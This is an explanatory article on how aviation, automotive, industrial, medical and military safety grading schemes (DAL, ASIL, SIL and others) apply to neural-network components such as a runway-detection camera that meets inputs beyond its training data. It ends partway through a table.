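# Severity classes and assurance levels for learned systems that meet inputs beyond their training

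## Failures, training data and the limits of what a system has learned

In safety certification, a regulator, or an assessor working to a published standard, accepts that a piece of equipment is safe enough to use. In aviation, road transport, industrial control, rail and medicine, certification rests largely on two linked grades. A severity class grades what can go wrong by the harm it can do. An assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop the part responsible, so a part whose failure could kill people needs much more evidence than one whose failure is a nuisance.

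Engineers developed severity classes and assurance levels for equipment designed from written requirements. They instead fit the behaviour of a learned component, such as a neural network, to data. The component can give wrong answers on inputs unlike that data, and nobody can list those inputs beforehand. Designers therefore often want the component to withhold its answer on such inputs, or the system to switch to a simpler mode. It is much less clear how the classes and levels apply to these responses.

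### A camera that looks for the runway

An aircraft on approach can find the runway using satellite positioning or the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams sent from the ground. Vision-based landing adds a camera. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a version in which a neural network predicts where the four corners of the runway lie in the image, with an uncertainty for the prediction. Conventional software then tracks the corners from frame to frame, computes the aircraft's position, and checks that the corners are geometrically consistent and belong to the expected runway.

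In *LARD 2.0*, a public collection of simulated landing images, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) divide the work slightly differently. A first network draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's corners and edge lines. The last stage computes the aircraft's position and attitude from those corners and lines, and needs no learning.

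The landing system's operational design domain is the declared set of conditions under which it is supposed to work. The aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within three degrees of the centreline on either side, and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The maximum permitted roll falls from 30 degrees to 10 as the aircraft nears the runway. The runway must have a "piano", the row of stripes across its threshold, and the weather must be good.

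The terms for what can go wrong come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, whether the part does nothing or does the wrong thing. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. For the runway camera, reporting no corners is one failure mode and reporting them twenty metres too far left is another.

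A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, including its effect on people, that one or more failures contribute to. The FAA has analysts consider the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. The same twenty-metre error is therefore a different failure condition 6,000 metres from the runway, where an airliner approaching at 140 knots has over 80 seconds left, than at 280 metres, where it has about four. Other industries instead grade hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm.

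A detector flags, during operation, an input or output that the rest of the system should not trust. Abstention means the component then withholds its normal output. The fallback is whatever takes over, such as the radio beams, a climb away for another attempt, or the pilot's eyesight. Graceful degradation is a planned move to reduced but still acceptable operation, such as continuing with radio guidance alone.

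The FAA's list of fail-safe design techniques already includes backup systems, failure warnings to the crew and the "designed failure path", which steers the effects of a failure towards less harm. These techniques respond to a failure, but a detector for unfamiliar images has to act even when no part has failed. The detector can miss an unfamiliar image and let a wrong output through, or abstain needlessly and discard a correct one.

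### Broken, badly designed, or not good enough

Hardware breaks at random, as when a connector corrodes, an image sensor stops working or a memory chip flips a bit. Nobody can tell which unit will fail next, but the failure rate across a large fleet is steady enough to measure. The FAA has attached probabilities to system failures since 1982.

Data on how fast parts wear out don't help predict design faults. If a programmer confuses feet with metres in the position calculation, every aircraft of the type carries the mistake and will go wrong in the same circumstances. The FAA calls such a mistake an error, and notes that errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. It addresses errors through development assurance, which is planned work to establish, to an adequate level of confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

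A performance insufficiency, in which a component is built as intended but is not good enough for the situation, is harder to classify. The camera may work, the code may meet its specification, and the network may be the one the engineers meant to install, yet the network still puts a corner in the wrong place because the paint has faded to the colour of the concrete. Ordinary sensors have this problem too (a radar's range shrinks in heavy rain), but engineers can usually write down their limits. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) treats "DNN insufficiency", the shortcomings of deep neural networks, as an issue that a safety argument must address in its own right. The paper links these shortcomings to the training data, since a network does fairly well on data from the same distribution but its accuracy can fall drastically on other data.

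An insufficiency can be partly a design fault, since somebody may have chosen the training images badly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which tests runway detection on an earlier version of the LARD images, traces part of a network's fragility to "development limitations" such as patchy coverage in the training set. But development assurance makes sense because enough work can be expected to find nearly all the errors that matter, and it is doubtful that this is true of learned systems. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) considers the set of all feasible pictures of a runway on approach. No finite training set covers it perfectly, so a network may make unforeseen errors on any new picture.

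Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed two experimental collision-avoidance tables into neural networks. Because the inputs are only a handful of numbers, such as the range and bearing of the other aircraft, rounded to a grid, the researchers could run each network at every grid point, compare its answer with the table, and store a correction wherever the two differed. In the best configurations, the networks alone reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. With the stored corrections, the system agrees with the table at every grid point, but the check does not cover the values in between.

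Nobody can check a system's answer for every image a camera could produce. Bougacha and colleagues use images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At eight bits for each of three colours, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and no master table lists the right answer for each one.

### Outside the domain, outside the data, or badly learned

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the possible inputs to a learned component into nested areas. The outermost area contains everything the system could meet in the world. Inside it is the operational design domain, and inside that is the smaller area that the trained model represents adequately. This innermost area has gaps where the data were adequate but the training did not make use of them. Problems can therefore come from inputs outside the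 design domain, in parts of the domain that the data cover poorly, or in these gaps.

Their example is a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images falls in the strip. A hole appears if the developers tuned training for the best overall score and the model never learned one particular sign.

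An approach to a small airfield whose runway has no piano-key markings at its threshold is outside the domain the runway camera was designed for, so nobody promised that the camera would work there.

An image with a second runway in view can fall within a system's defined domain but be unlike anything in its training data. Dario and colleagues define their domain so that the aircraft must be inside the approach cone (the permitted range of positions and angles) of exactly one runway, which allows another runway elsewhere in the picture. But they trained on the first LARD collection, which contained only single-runway airports, as Bougacha and colleagues point out, while about 80 per cent of commercial air traffic goes through airports with two or more runways.

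Holes, where the system gives a wrong answer to an input that both the domain and the training data cover, are the least visible kind of failure. Suppose the training set has plenty of clear-day approaches from five kilometres out, where the runway is a small sliver in the image. The network may still draw boxes that are a little too loose around these distant runways, because the nearer images dominate its score. Dario and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors and concede that it is rarely possible to find out why a given one occurred.

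Terminology gets slippery here. Hodge and colleagues count the holes as out of distribution with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues count them as in distribution. The second usage is the clearer one. An out-of-distribution input is then an input unlike what the training distribution would produce, the training distribution being the range and relative frequency of situations in the training data. For the inputs on which a model is right there is a separate name, from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*: the model scope. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) the true answer, the scope is the set

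$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A different network trained on the same images will generally have a different scope. Since Ω(*x*) is unknown in flight, nobody can directly check whether the current image is inside the network's scope.

### Two borders that do not coincide

Development teams choose where the design domain ends, and their choices differ. Bougacha and colleagues set the limit at three degrees from the centreline and Dario and colleagues at four, so the same camera image from an aircraft 3.5 degrees off is outside the first team's domain but inside the second's. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a correct and complete definition of the domain a precondition for good training data. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems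 in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, developers get no further guidance on how to write that definition.

The border of the training distribution depends on which images went into the training set, and it can differ from the border of the declared domain. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the approach cone and found only 7,868, about 64 per cent, inside it. The other 4,344 showed runways from positions or angles that the domain excludes, and the researchers removed them before training. A network trained on the whole set would have seen thousands of such views, so another one in flight would be outside its domain but well within its training distribution. The opposite happens with the second runway, or with a smear on the lens during a textbook approach, when every declared condition holds but the picture is unlike anything in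 the data.

Neither border is a reliable guide to where the errors are. Dario and colleagues trained the network only on images inside the cone, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data. By a strict measure of overlap, it got about 20 per cent of them wrong. Calculating from their figures for a simple check on aircraft position, the error rate was roughly 20 per cent inside the cone and 22 per cent outside it, so leaving the domain made little difference in this test. This evidence is limited, because the images are simulated and the check covered only position and attitude, not weather or markings, but it does count against treating the edge of the domain as the edge of competence.

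EASA's own definition blurs the distinction somewhat. Its design domain includes the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters, so a change in how often dusk approaches occur could in principle count as leaving the domain, even if every approach is within limits. In practice, it is easy to check in flight whether a parameter is within its range, such as whether an angle of 3.5 degrees is allowed. Checking the distribution is harder, because a single image can be more or less probable under the training distribution but cannot show that the distribution has changed.

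### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures, and unfamiliar objects

When the inputs do drift away from the training data, it matters what has changed. Let *x* be the image and *y* the correct answer, here the position of the runway in it. In a covariate shift, as Hodge and colleagues define it, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays as it was:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{flight}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{flight}}(y \mid x).$$

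The standard example of covariate shift is a network trained on daytime images and used at night. The runway is in the same place but looks different. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include unexpectedly severe weather, an unbalanced training set, and equipment faults such as a camera that has started to blur. A random hardware fault in the lens can therefore reach the network as a covariate shift, so the kinds of fault are less separate in operation than their definitions suggest.

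Dario and colleagues produced shifts of this sort by artificially degrading their test images without changing the recorded aircraft position. The share of images the network got wrong rose from 20 per cent to 29 per cent with the heaviest fog and to 82 per cent with the heaviest camera noise. Their written domain excludes fog but does not mention camera noise, which caused far more errors. EASA calls data like the noisy images novelties, meaning that they are inside the domain as written but would have been outside it if the domain had included at least one more parameter.

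Inputs can also change when a new class of object appears. Hodge and colleagues count this as a semantic shift, in which either the set of labels changes or the correct label for the same input changes (which they call a concept shift). Suppose that a network's only category is "runway" and that its training data contains no closed runways, which airport staff mark with large painted crosses. Under a covariate shift, the network could still have given the right answer, and more images of the same kind may well teach it to do so. But any box this network draws around a closed runway is misleading, and withholding the answer may be the best thing it can do until someone adds the category.

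When a camera fails, an analyst names the failure mode, works out the resulting failure condition, finds its severity class, and requires development work to match that class. This routine is hard to apply to a network that withholds its answer because the image looks strange. Nothing has broken, nobody can list the images that would trigger the response, and the designers may have intended it. The crew still loses its guidance, possibly with four seconds left. Can that response, and the parts that produce it, be graded as other failures are?

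## How severity becomes an assurance level

Engineers usually grade a failure from the top down. They start with what the aircraft, car or machine has to do, work out who could get hurt if it does that wrongly or not at all, and then decide how carefully to develop the parts responsible. Each industry has its own rules, which differ on what to consider besides the possible harm.

### Aviation: grading the effect

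An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list what the aircraft and its systems do, such as telling the autopilot where the runway is, and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The FAA wants them to do this early in the design and focus on effects on the operation, leaving equipment details for later. They can therefore grade the severity of a runway position error before anyone has decided whether a camera or a radio receiver will supply the position.

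The analysts put each failure condition into one of five severity classes. The class limits how often the condition may occur and sets a development assurance level (DAL) for the function whose failure causes it.

| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
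| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limits are averages over the working life of every aircraft of the type, and they are deliberately approximate. The FAA may accept up to three times the listed figure for a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The figure for minor conditions is only for reference, and applicants don't have to do any calculations for it.

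The letters come from ARP4754, a guideline on developing aircraft systems from the engineering society SAE International. The FAA recognises it as an acceptable method, and EASA proposed amending AMC 25.1309, its counterpart to the FAA's guidance, to take account of the ARP4754A edition. The current edition is ARP4754B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains it further in non-binding recommendations.

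Suppose the runway camera reports a wrong position and no warning appears. Far from the runway on a clear day, the crew has time to notice, and an analyst might call the failure condition major. Near the end of the approach, with the autopilot flying, the same error could put the aircraft into the ground short of the runway, a catastrophic failure condition. A function needs the assurance level that matches its worst failure condition, so this one would need level A.

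Analysts may count on the crew to notice and correct a failure, but the FAA then wants confirmation that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably act in time. The FAA considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible at present, so it doesn't ask for a probability that the crew will succeed. The effect of the crew's abilities on the severity class is therefore a matter of judgement.

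The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to a rough calculation by British regulators, who set safety standards for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the total equally:

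$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at this limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause six accidents. The FAA says the limits aren't goals for the accident rate, and meeting them is not enough to show that a design is safe. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

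A landing aid works for only a few minutes of each flight, so averaging over the whole flight would understate its risk. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA has applicants divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. Suppose a fault in the landing aid causes a crash once in 100 million landings, and flights last ten hours. The FAA's method gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit, while averaging over the whole flight would give 10⁻⁹ and appear to meet it.

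The assurance level depends only on the severity of a failure's effect. The frequency of bad weather or awkward runways matters later, when the applicant calculates whether a failure condition stays within its probability limit. Even then, the FAA usually has applicants assume a probability of 1 for situations the aircraft is designed to handle, such as flying on instruments in cloud.

### Cars: harm, exposure and control

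ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its grades are the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. QM (quality management) ranks below A and means that a carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

Analysts rate each hazard in three ways. Severity is the harm a crash would do, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how well the driver or others nearby could still avoid the harm. The percentages below are the standard's guide values.

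| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | Normal: at least 90% do |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% do |
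| 4 | – | High: over 10% | – |

The next table combines the ratings. Each cell gives the result for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

If all three classes are above zero, the sum of their numbers sets the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Lowering exposure by one class therefore offsets raising severity by one class. A fault that could kill someone needs only ordinary quality management if the situation is uncommon (E2) and nearly every driver would cope (C1).

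In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a worked example for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts identified five hazards, rated them across 48 driving scenarios and gave each hazard the ASIL from its worst scenario. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane. This is ASIL B if the driver is watching the road and ASIL D if the driver is distracted.

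Evidence on how quickly drivers respond was patchy. One study cited by NHTSA found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert, while others suggested that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in ten. NHTSA also found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel, so it gave them the worst controllability rating, C3.

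Both ratings are hard to estimate for a situation nobody has thought of. To rate controllability, an analyst has to know what the driver will face. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method with example results, but only for collisions that involve the motion-control systems of passenger cars, and its examples can't cover unforeseen situations.

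To rate exposure, the analyst has to describe the situation, and a narrower description covers fewer occasions. Driving in rain may be E3, while driving in rain at dusk past roadworks with a trailer ahead may be E1. Under ISO 26262, analysts must not divide situations so finely that the ASIL falls without good reason. This rule is hard to apply to out-of-distribution inputs, since each one may be extremely rare even though such inputs are fairly common as a group.

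The exposure rating also works best when the fault and the situation are independent. ISO 26262 defines exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous if "coincident with the failure mode". Suppose a loose connector cuts out once in a million driving hours, and a car spends 1 per cent of its driving time on wet roads at night. The two coincide once in 100 million hours. But if a learned component loses the lane markings whenever the road is wet and dark, the situation causes the fault, which is then present for 1 per cent of the car's driving time. Giving the hazard a lower ASIL because the situation is uncommon would be a mistake. The FAA warns applicants about the same dependence when they multiply the probability of a failure by the probability of a weather condition.

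A cautious analyst can assume the worst ratings for exposure and controllability, E4 and C3. Severity alone then decides the result, with B for S1, C for S2 and D for S3, so the road scheme works like the aviation one. This avoids estimates that nobody can support, but every fault that could kill someone would need the strictest and most expensive development.

### Industrial plant: how much risk to remove

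IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is an adaptation of it. Under IEC 61508, each safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high, has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Analysts choose the level by working out how much risk the function has to remove.

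Take a chemical reactor in which the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years. Without protection, the vessel would burst and kill someone. The plant's operator is prepared to tolerate one such accident in 20,000 years. The largest acceptable probability that the protection fails when the plant needs it is then

$$P = \frac{1/20{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

An electronic shutdown system that provided all of this protection would need SIL 3. If the reactor also has an independent relief valve that works nine times in ten, the electronics can be allowed to fail once in 200 demands, so SIL 2 is enough.

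| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure when needed (used at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (used more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns separate systems by how often they have to act. The shutdown system sits idle for years before it is needed, so the measure is the chance that it fails on that occasion. For the brakes of a machine in constant use, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 3, this rate means one dangerous failure in roughly 1,100 to 11,000 years of continuous operation.

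Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls SILs one-dimensional, because they involve only the probability of failure, and ASILs three-dimensional. That fairly describes the targets in the table, but not how analysts arrive at them. In the risk graph, one of the methods in IEC 61508, analysts consider how bad the accident would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how often the dangerous event would occur without protection. The first three factors closely resemble the ratings for cars.

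The reactor calculation needs a demand rate, once in ten years in the example. A plant's operator can often get this from maintenance records or experience with similar equipment. For a runway camera, the corresponding figure would be how often it meets images it can't handle, and nobody has a record of those before the system enters service.

### Medical devices and military equipment

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes without estimating the probability that it will fail. Analysts assume that it will fail and consider what harm could follow, taking into account protections outside the software. In the version amended in 2015, software is in class A if it can't lead to an unacceptable risk, in class B if the possible injury is not serious, and in class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Software in an infusion pump that could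 deliver a fatal overdose is in class C. Adding a mechanical limiter that keeps the flow harmless could move it to class A.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, analysts assess hardware by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they replace the probability with a control category, which describes how much authority the software has over the hazard. Severity and control category together determine a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

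Suppose an error in the runway position could be catastrophic. If the autopilot follows the position directly, the index is 1, and developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then do in-depth safety testing. If the position is only one of several pieces of information the crew uses to make decisions, the index can be 3, and the standard doesn't require developers to analyse the detailed design or the code for safety.

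| Scheme | What analysts consider | Grades, from lowest to strictest |
|---|---|---|
| AC/AMC 25.1309 with ARP4754 | Severity of the effect | DAL E to A |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | QM, then ASIL A to D |
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction that the function must provide | SIL 1 to 4 |
| IEC 62304 | Severity after outside protections, assuming that the software fails | Class A to C |
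| MIL-STD-882E, for software | Severity and the software's authority over the hazard | Index 5 to 1 |

An "A" is the strictest grade in aviation but the most lenient in medicine. Even grades that are both the strictest on their scales, such as DAL A and ASIL D, don't require the same work.

### What a level claims about software

Aircraft engineers once found design errors by inspecting a system and testing it exhaustively until they had fully characterised its behaviour. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems. Engineers may be unable to list every state of a complex system, or there may be too many to test, so they use development assurance instead. How rigorous this assurance must be depends on the severity of the possible effects.

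DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA recognises, sets out the detailed rules for aircraft software. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. Higher levels add objectives and require someone other than the developer to check more of them.

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How much of the code's structure the tests must exercise |
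|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement must run |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose the landing software rejects a position if the runway corners are inconsistent or the image is too old. At level C, one test in which the program rejects a position may be enough, because it runs the statement that does the rejecting. Level B also requires a test in which the program accepts a position. Level A requires three tests: one with neither problem, one with only inconsistent corners, and one with only an old image. Together they show that either problem alone can cause a rejection.

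None of this work measures how often the software will fail. The catastrophic row of the aviation table lists level A alongside a rate of less than one failure in a billion hours, but that rate does not describe level A software. The FAA intends its probability figures only for contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable", such as random hardware faults, whereas the level deals with development errors. Analysts assign no probability to software errors in a fault tree, the diagram they use to combine failure probabilities.

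ISO 26262 makes the same division between hardware and software. For ASIL D, one of its targets for random hardware faults is a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and it sets no equivalent target for software. IEC 61508 has tables of recommended software techniques that get more demanding as the SIL rises, but developers don't have to show that the finished code meets the failure rate in the SIL band.

Rigour therefore substitutes for a measurement that developers usually can't make, because testing for very low failure rates takes impractically long. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle*, criticised the draft for substituting good software engineering practice for software safety, but acknowledged that other industry standards did the same. The criticism is reasonable, because a team can carefully build software that exactly meets a bad requirement.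 Development assurance includes checking the requirements, but the people doing it can only check for situations they think of.

The best evidence in favour of rigour is the service record. The FAA has kept its probability figures since the 1970s because it believes that aircraft developed using fail-safe design and its combination of judgement and calculation have remained acceptably safe. The record supports these methods taken together, but it can't show how much of the safety came from the development level, or that level A software fails less often than level B software.

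The record also doesn't carry over easily to learned components. A few images may be enough to run every statement in a neural network's code, because most of the code multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, but these coverage rules apply only to the code. EASA has proposed a counterpart for learned components, called learning assurance.

### Splitting a level between independent parts

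If a catastrophe happens only when two independent functions both fail, developing both to the strictest level may be wasteful. ARP4754 therefore has engineers identify each functional failure set, which is a function or group of independent functions whose failure leads to a particular failure condition. If the set contains several functions, the engineers have two options.

| Failure condition | Level for one function alone | Option 1 | Option 2 |
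|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One function at A, the others at least C | Two functions at B, the others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | One function at B, the others at least D | Two functions at C, the others at least D |
| Major | C | One function at C | Two functions at D |

Each function also needs the level for the worst effect it could have by itself. If that effect is catastrophic, the function stays at level A, whatever its partners do.

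One example is an autopilot that follows the runway position only while the camera and the radio beams agree. In this example, following a wrong position near the ground would be catastrophic, and losing the guidance would be no worse than major. The aircraft can follow a wrong position in three ways: the camera and the radio receiver are wrong in the same way, the camera is wrong and the comparison fails to detect the error, or the radio receiver is wrong and the comparison fails to detect the error. Each pair of failures is a functional failure set, and the assurance levels have to satisfy all three. Engineers can do this by developing the camera, the receiver and the comparison to level B. If they develop the camera only to level C, they have to develop both the receiver and the comparison to level A.

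The reduction depends on independence, and ARP4754 defines two kinds. Two functions are independent if they have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement can't affect both. Two items, the hardware or software that carries out the functions, are independent if developing them separately keeps the same mistake out of both. If two teams write separate programs from the same requirements, only the items are independent. The engineers can then lower the level for the programs but must keep the full level for the work on the requirements.

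ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones whose levels add up to the original, counting QM as 0 and ASILs A to D as 1 to 4. ASIL D can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because some obligations still depend on it, including the targets for random hardware failures. Decomposition instead lowers the rigour of the work against design errors, which is a further sign that an ASIL isn't simply a failure rate.

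In the lane-centring system, for example, drifting out of the lane is an ASIL D hazard when the car is driving itself and the driver is not watching. NHTSA notes that braking the wheels on one side (differential braking) can turn the car, and that some designs could use this as a backup if the steering fails. The engineers could therefore develop the steering to C(D) and the backup braking to A(D), provided that each can keep the car in its lane without the other. This needs checking, because NHTSA also notes that differential braking is poorly suited to continuous control. Even if each can work alone, both depend on the same camera to find the lane. An error in finding the lane would affect both, so the camera's lane detection stays at ASIL D.

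IEC 61508 has a third version of this rule, in which two sufficiently independent elements suitable for one SIL can together count as suitable for the next one up. Two parts can each be one level below the target in aviation and under IEC 61508, but two levels below it for an ASIL D requirement. The grades aren't directly comparable, so the carmakers' rule isn't necessarily easier. All three rules are engineering conventions, and none is based on measurements of how often two carefully developed programs fail together. They make sense only if the parts are unlikely to share a mistake.

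Using separate teams and separate code may not be enough to make the failures of learned components independent. Two networks trained on the same single-runway images may both choose the wrong one of two parallel runways. If an applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. So if the two networks' errors could cause a catastrophe, adding the second network would not lower the required assurance level.

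## What can be classified when failure modes cannot be listed

All the grading schemes start with analysts writing down what could go wrong. This is awkward for a learned component, because some of its failures will come from inputs that nobody thought of. Traditional safety assurance, as Hodge and colleagues describe it, needs the bulk of the safety knowledge in advance. A sceptic could argue that severity classes are therefore no use here:

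1. Analysts can classify a component's failures only if they have a complete list of them.
2. Nobody can list the ways a learned component will fail on unforeseen inputs.
3. So nobody can classify those failures.

The claim that nobody can list the failure modes of a learned system has good support. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They expect the operating conditions of such networks to be unbounded for most practical purposes. They also warn that it is hard to prove that analysts have identified every failure condition, and say their own list is not exhaustive.

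Severity classes apply to failure conditions of the whole aircraft, not to failure modes of a component. They can therefore be assigned without a complete list of the component's failure modes.

### Grading an effect without knowing its cause

Daedalean has flight-tested a camera-based landing system, and a project report by the company and the FAA includes a functional hazard assessment of it. One entry is wrong landing guidance with no warning. The grade is major if the guidance only advises a pilot, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. It rises to catastrophic if the guidance steers an aircraft with no pilot, because it could fly a working aircraft into the ground.

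Neither grade depends on why the guidance is wrong. A smeared lens, a second runway, a programming mistake and a cause nobody has thought of all lead to the same entry. On one test flight, incorrect data in the runway database made the guidance slightly inaccurate. An analyst who had never considered the database would still have had a severity class for that inaccuracy.

EASA discusses the same landing system in its concept paper and allows for failure conditions up to hazardous, even when the system only advises the pilot. That is one class above the grade in the project report. The disagreement is about the effect of a failure, so a longer list of difficult images would not settle which classification is right.

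Even a complete list of a network's errors would not show which ones matter. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images as it moves along a runway. The researchers labelled images both by the size of the network's error and by whether the aircraft would end up in an unsafe state. The two labels often disagreed. Some errors were harmless, but mistaking other runway markings for the centreline caused the whole system to fail.

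### Methods that do need the failure modes

Failure mode and effects analysis works from the bottom up. Engineers go through a system part by part, list how each part can fail, and trace the consequences upwards. If they leave out a failure mode, they don't trace its effects. The method suits a connector or a valve, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Paul and colleagues note that it isn't always possible to pick out a part of a network and trace it to a requirement.

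A fault tree starts from a failure condition and works down to its causes. Daedalean and the FAA's tree for wrong guidance without a warning includes branches for following the wrong runway, following an object that isn't a runway, and a crew member selecting the wrong runway. Analysts need a probability for every branch to calculate the probability of the failure condition, and any branch they leave out is treated as having zero probability.

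The branches can be broad, though. "Follows the wrong runway" covers every image that could cause the mistake, so unforeseen images don't necessarily leave a gap in the diagram, but somebody still has to estimate how often those images will cause the mistake.

Diagnostic coverage has the same difficulty. It is the share of a part's dangerous failures that built-in checks detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{detected}} + \lambda_{\text{undetected}}},$$

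where each λ is a failure rate. Suppose engineers know of dangerous camera faults that together occur 100 times in a billion hours, and their checks detect 90 of them. The coverage appears to be 90 per cent. If there is also an unlisted fault that occurs 100 times in a billion hours and escapes the checks, the true coverage is only 45 per cent.

EASA expects applicants to draw up a taxonomy of a learned component's failures. If the safety assessment needs numbers, applicants should use their performance measurements to estimate conservatively how likely each failure mode is. EASA acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against a claimed failure rate than against a severity class.

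### Listing outputs instead of causes

Analysts can describe a component's failures by how its output is wrong, regardless of the internal cause. They apply guidewords, which are short prompts, to each output in turn. Chemical engineers began using guidewords in the 1960s to ask what would happen if a pipe carried no flow, more flow or reverse flow. Common guidewords for software are omission (no output when one is due), commission (an output when none is due), too early, too late and wrong value.

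This list is finite, and it covers every possible departure from the correct output. If an output is due, the component either gives it or doesn't. If it does, the timing and the value can each be right or wrong. This follows from logic, so analysts don't need to have seen the image that causes the error.

The next table sorts the grades in the assessment by Daedalean and the FAA by guideword. A dash means the assessment has no separate grade. The report includes the column for landing without a pilot only as an example.

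| Guideword | What happens | Guidance advises a pilot | Landing without a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
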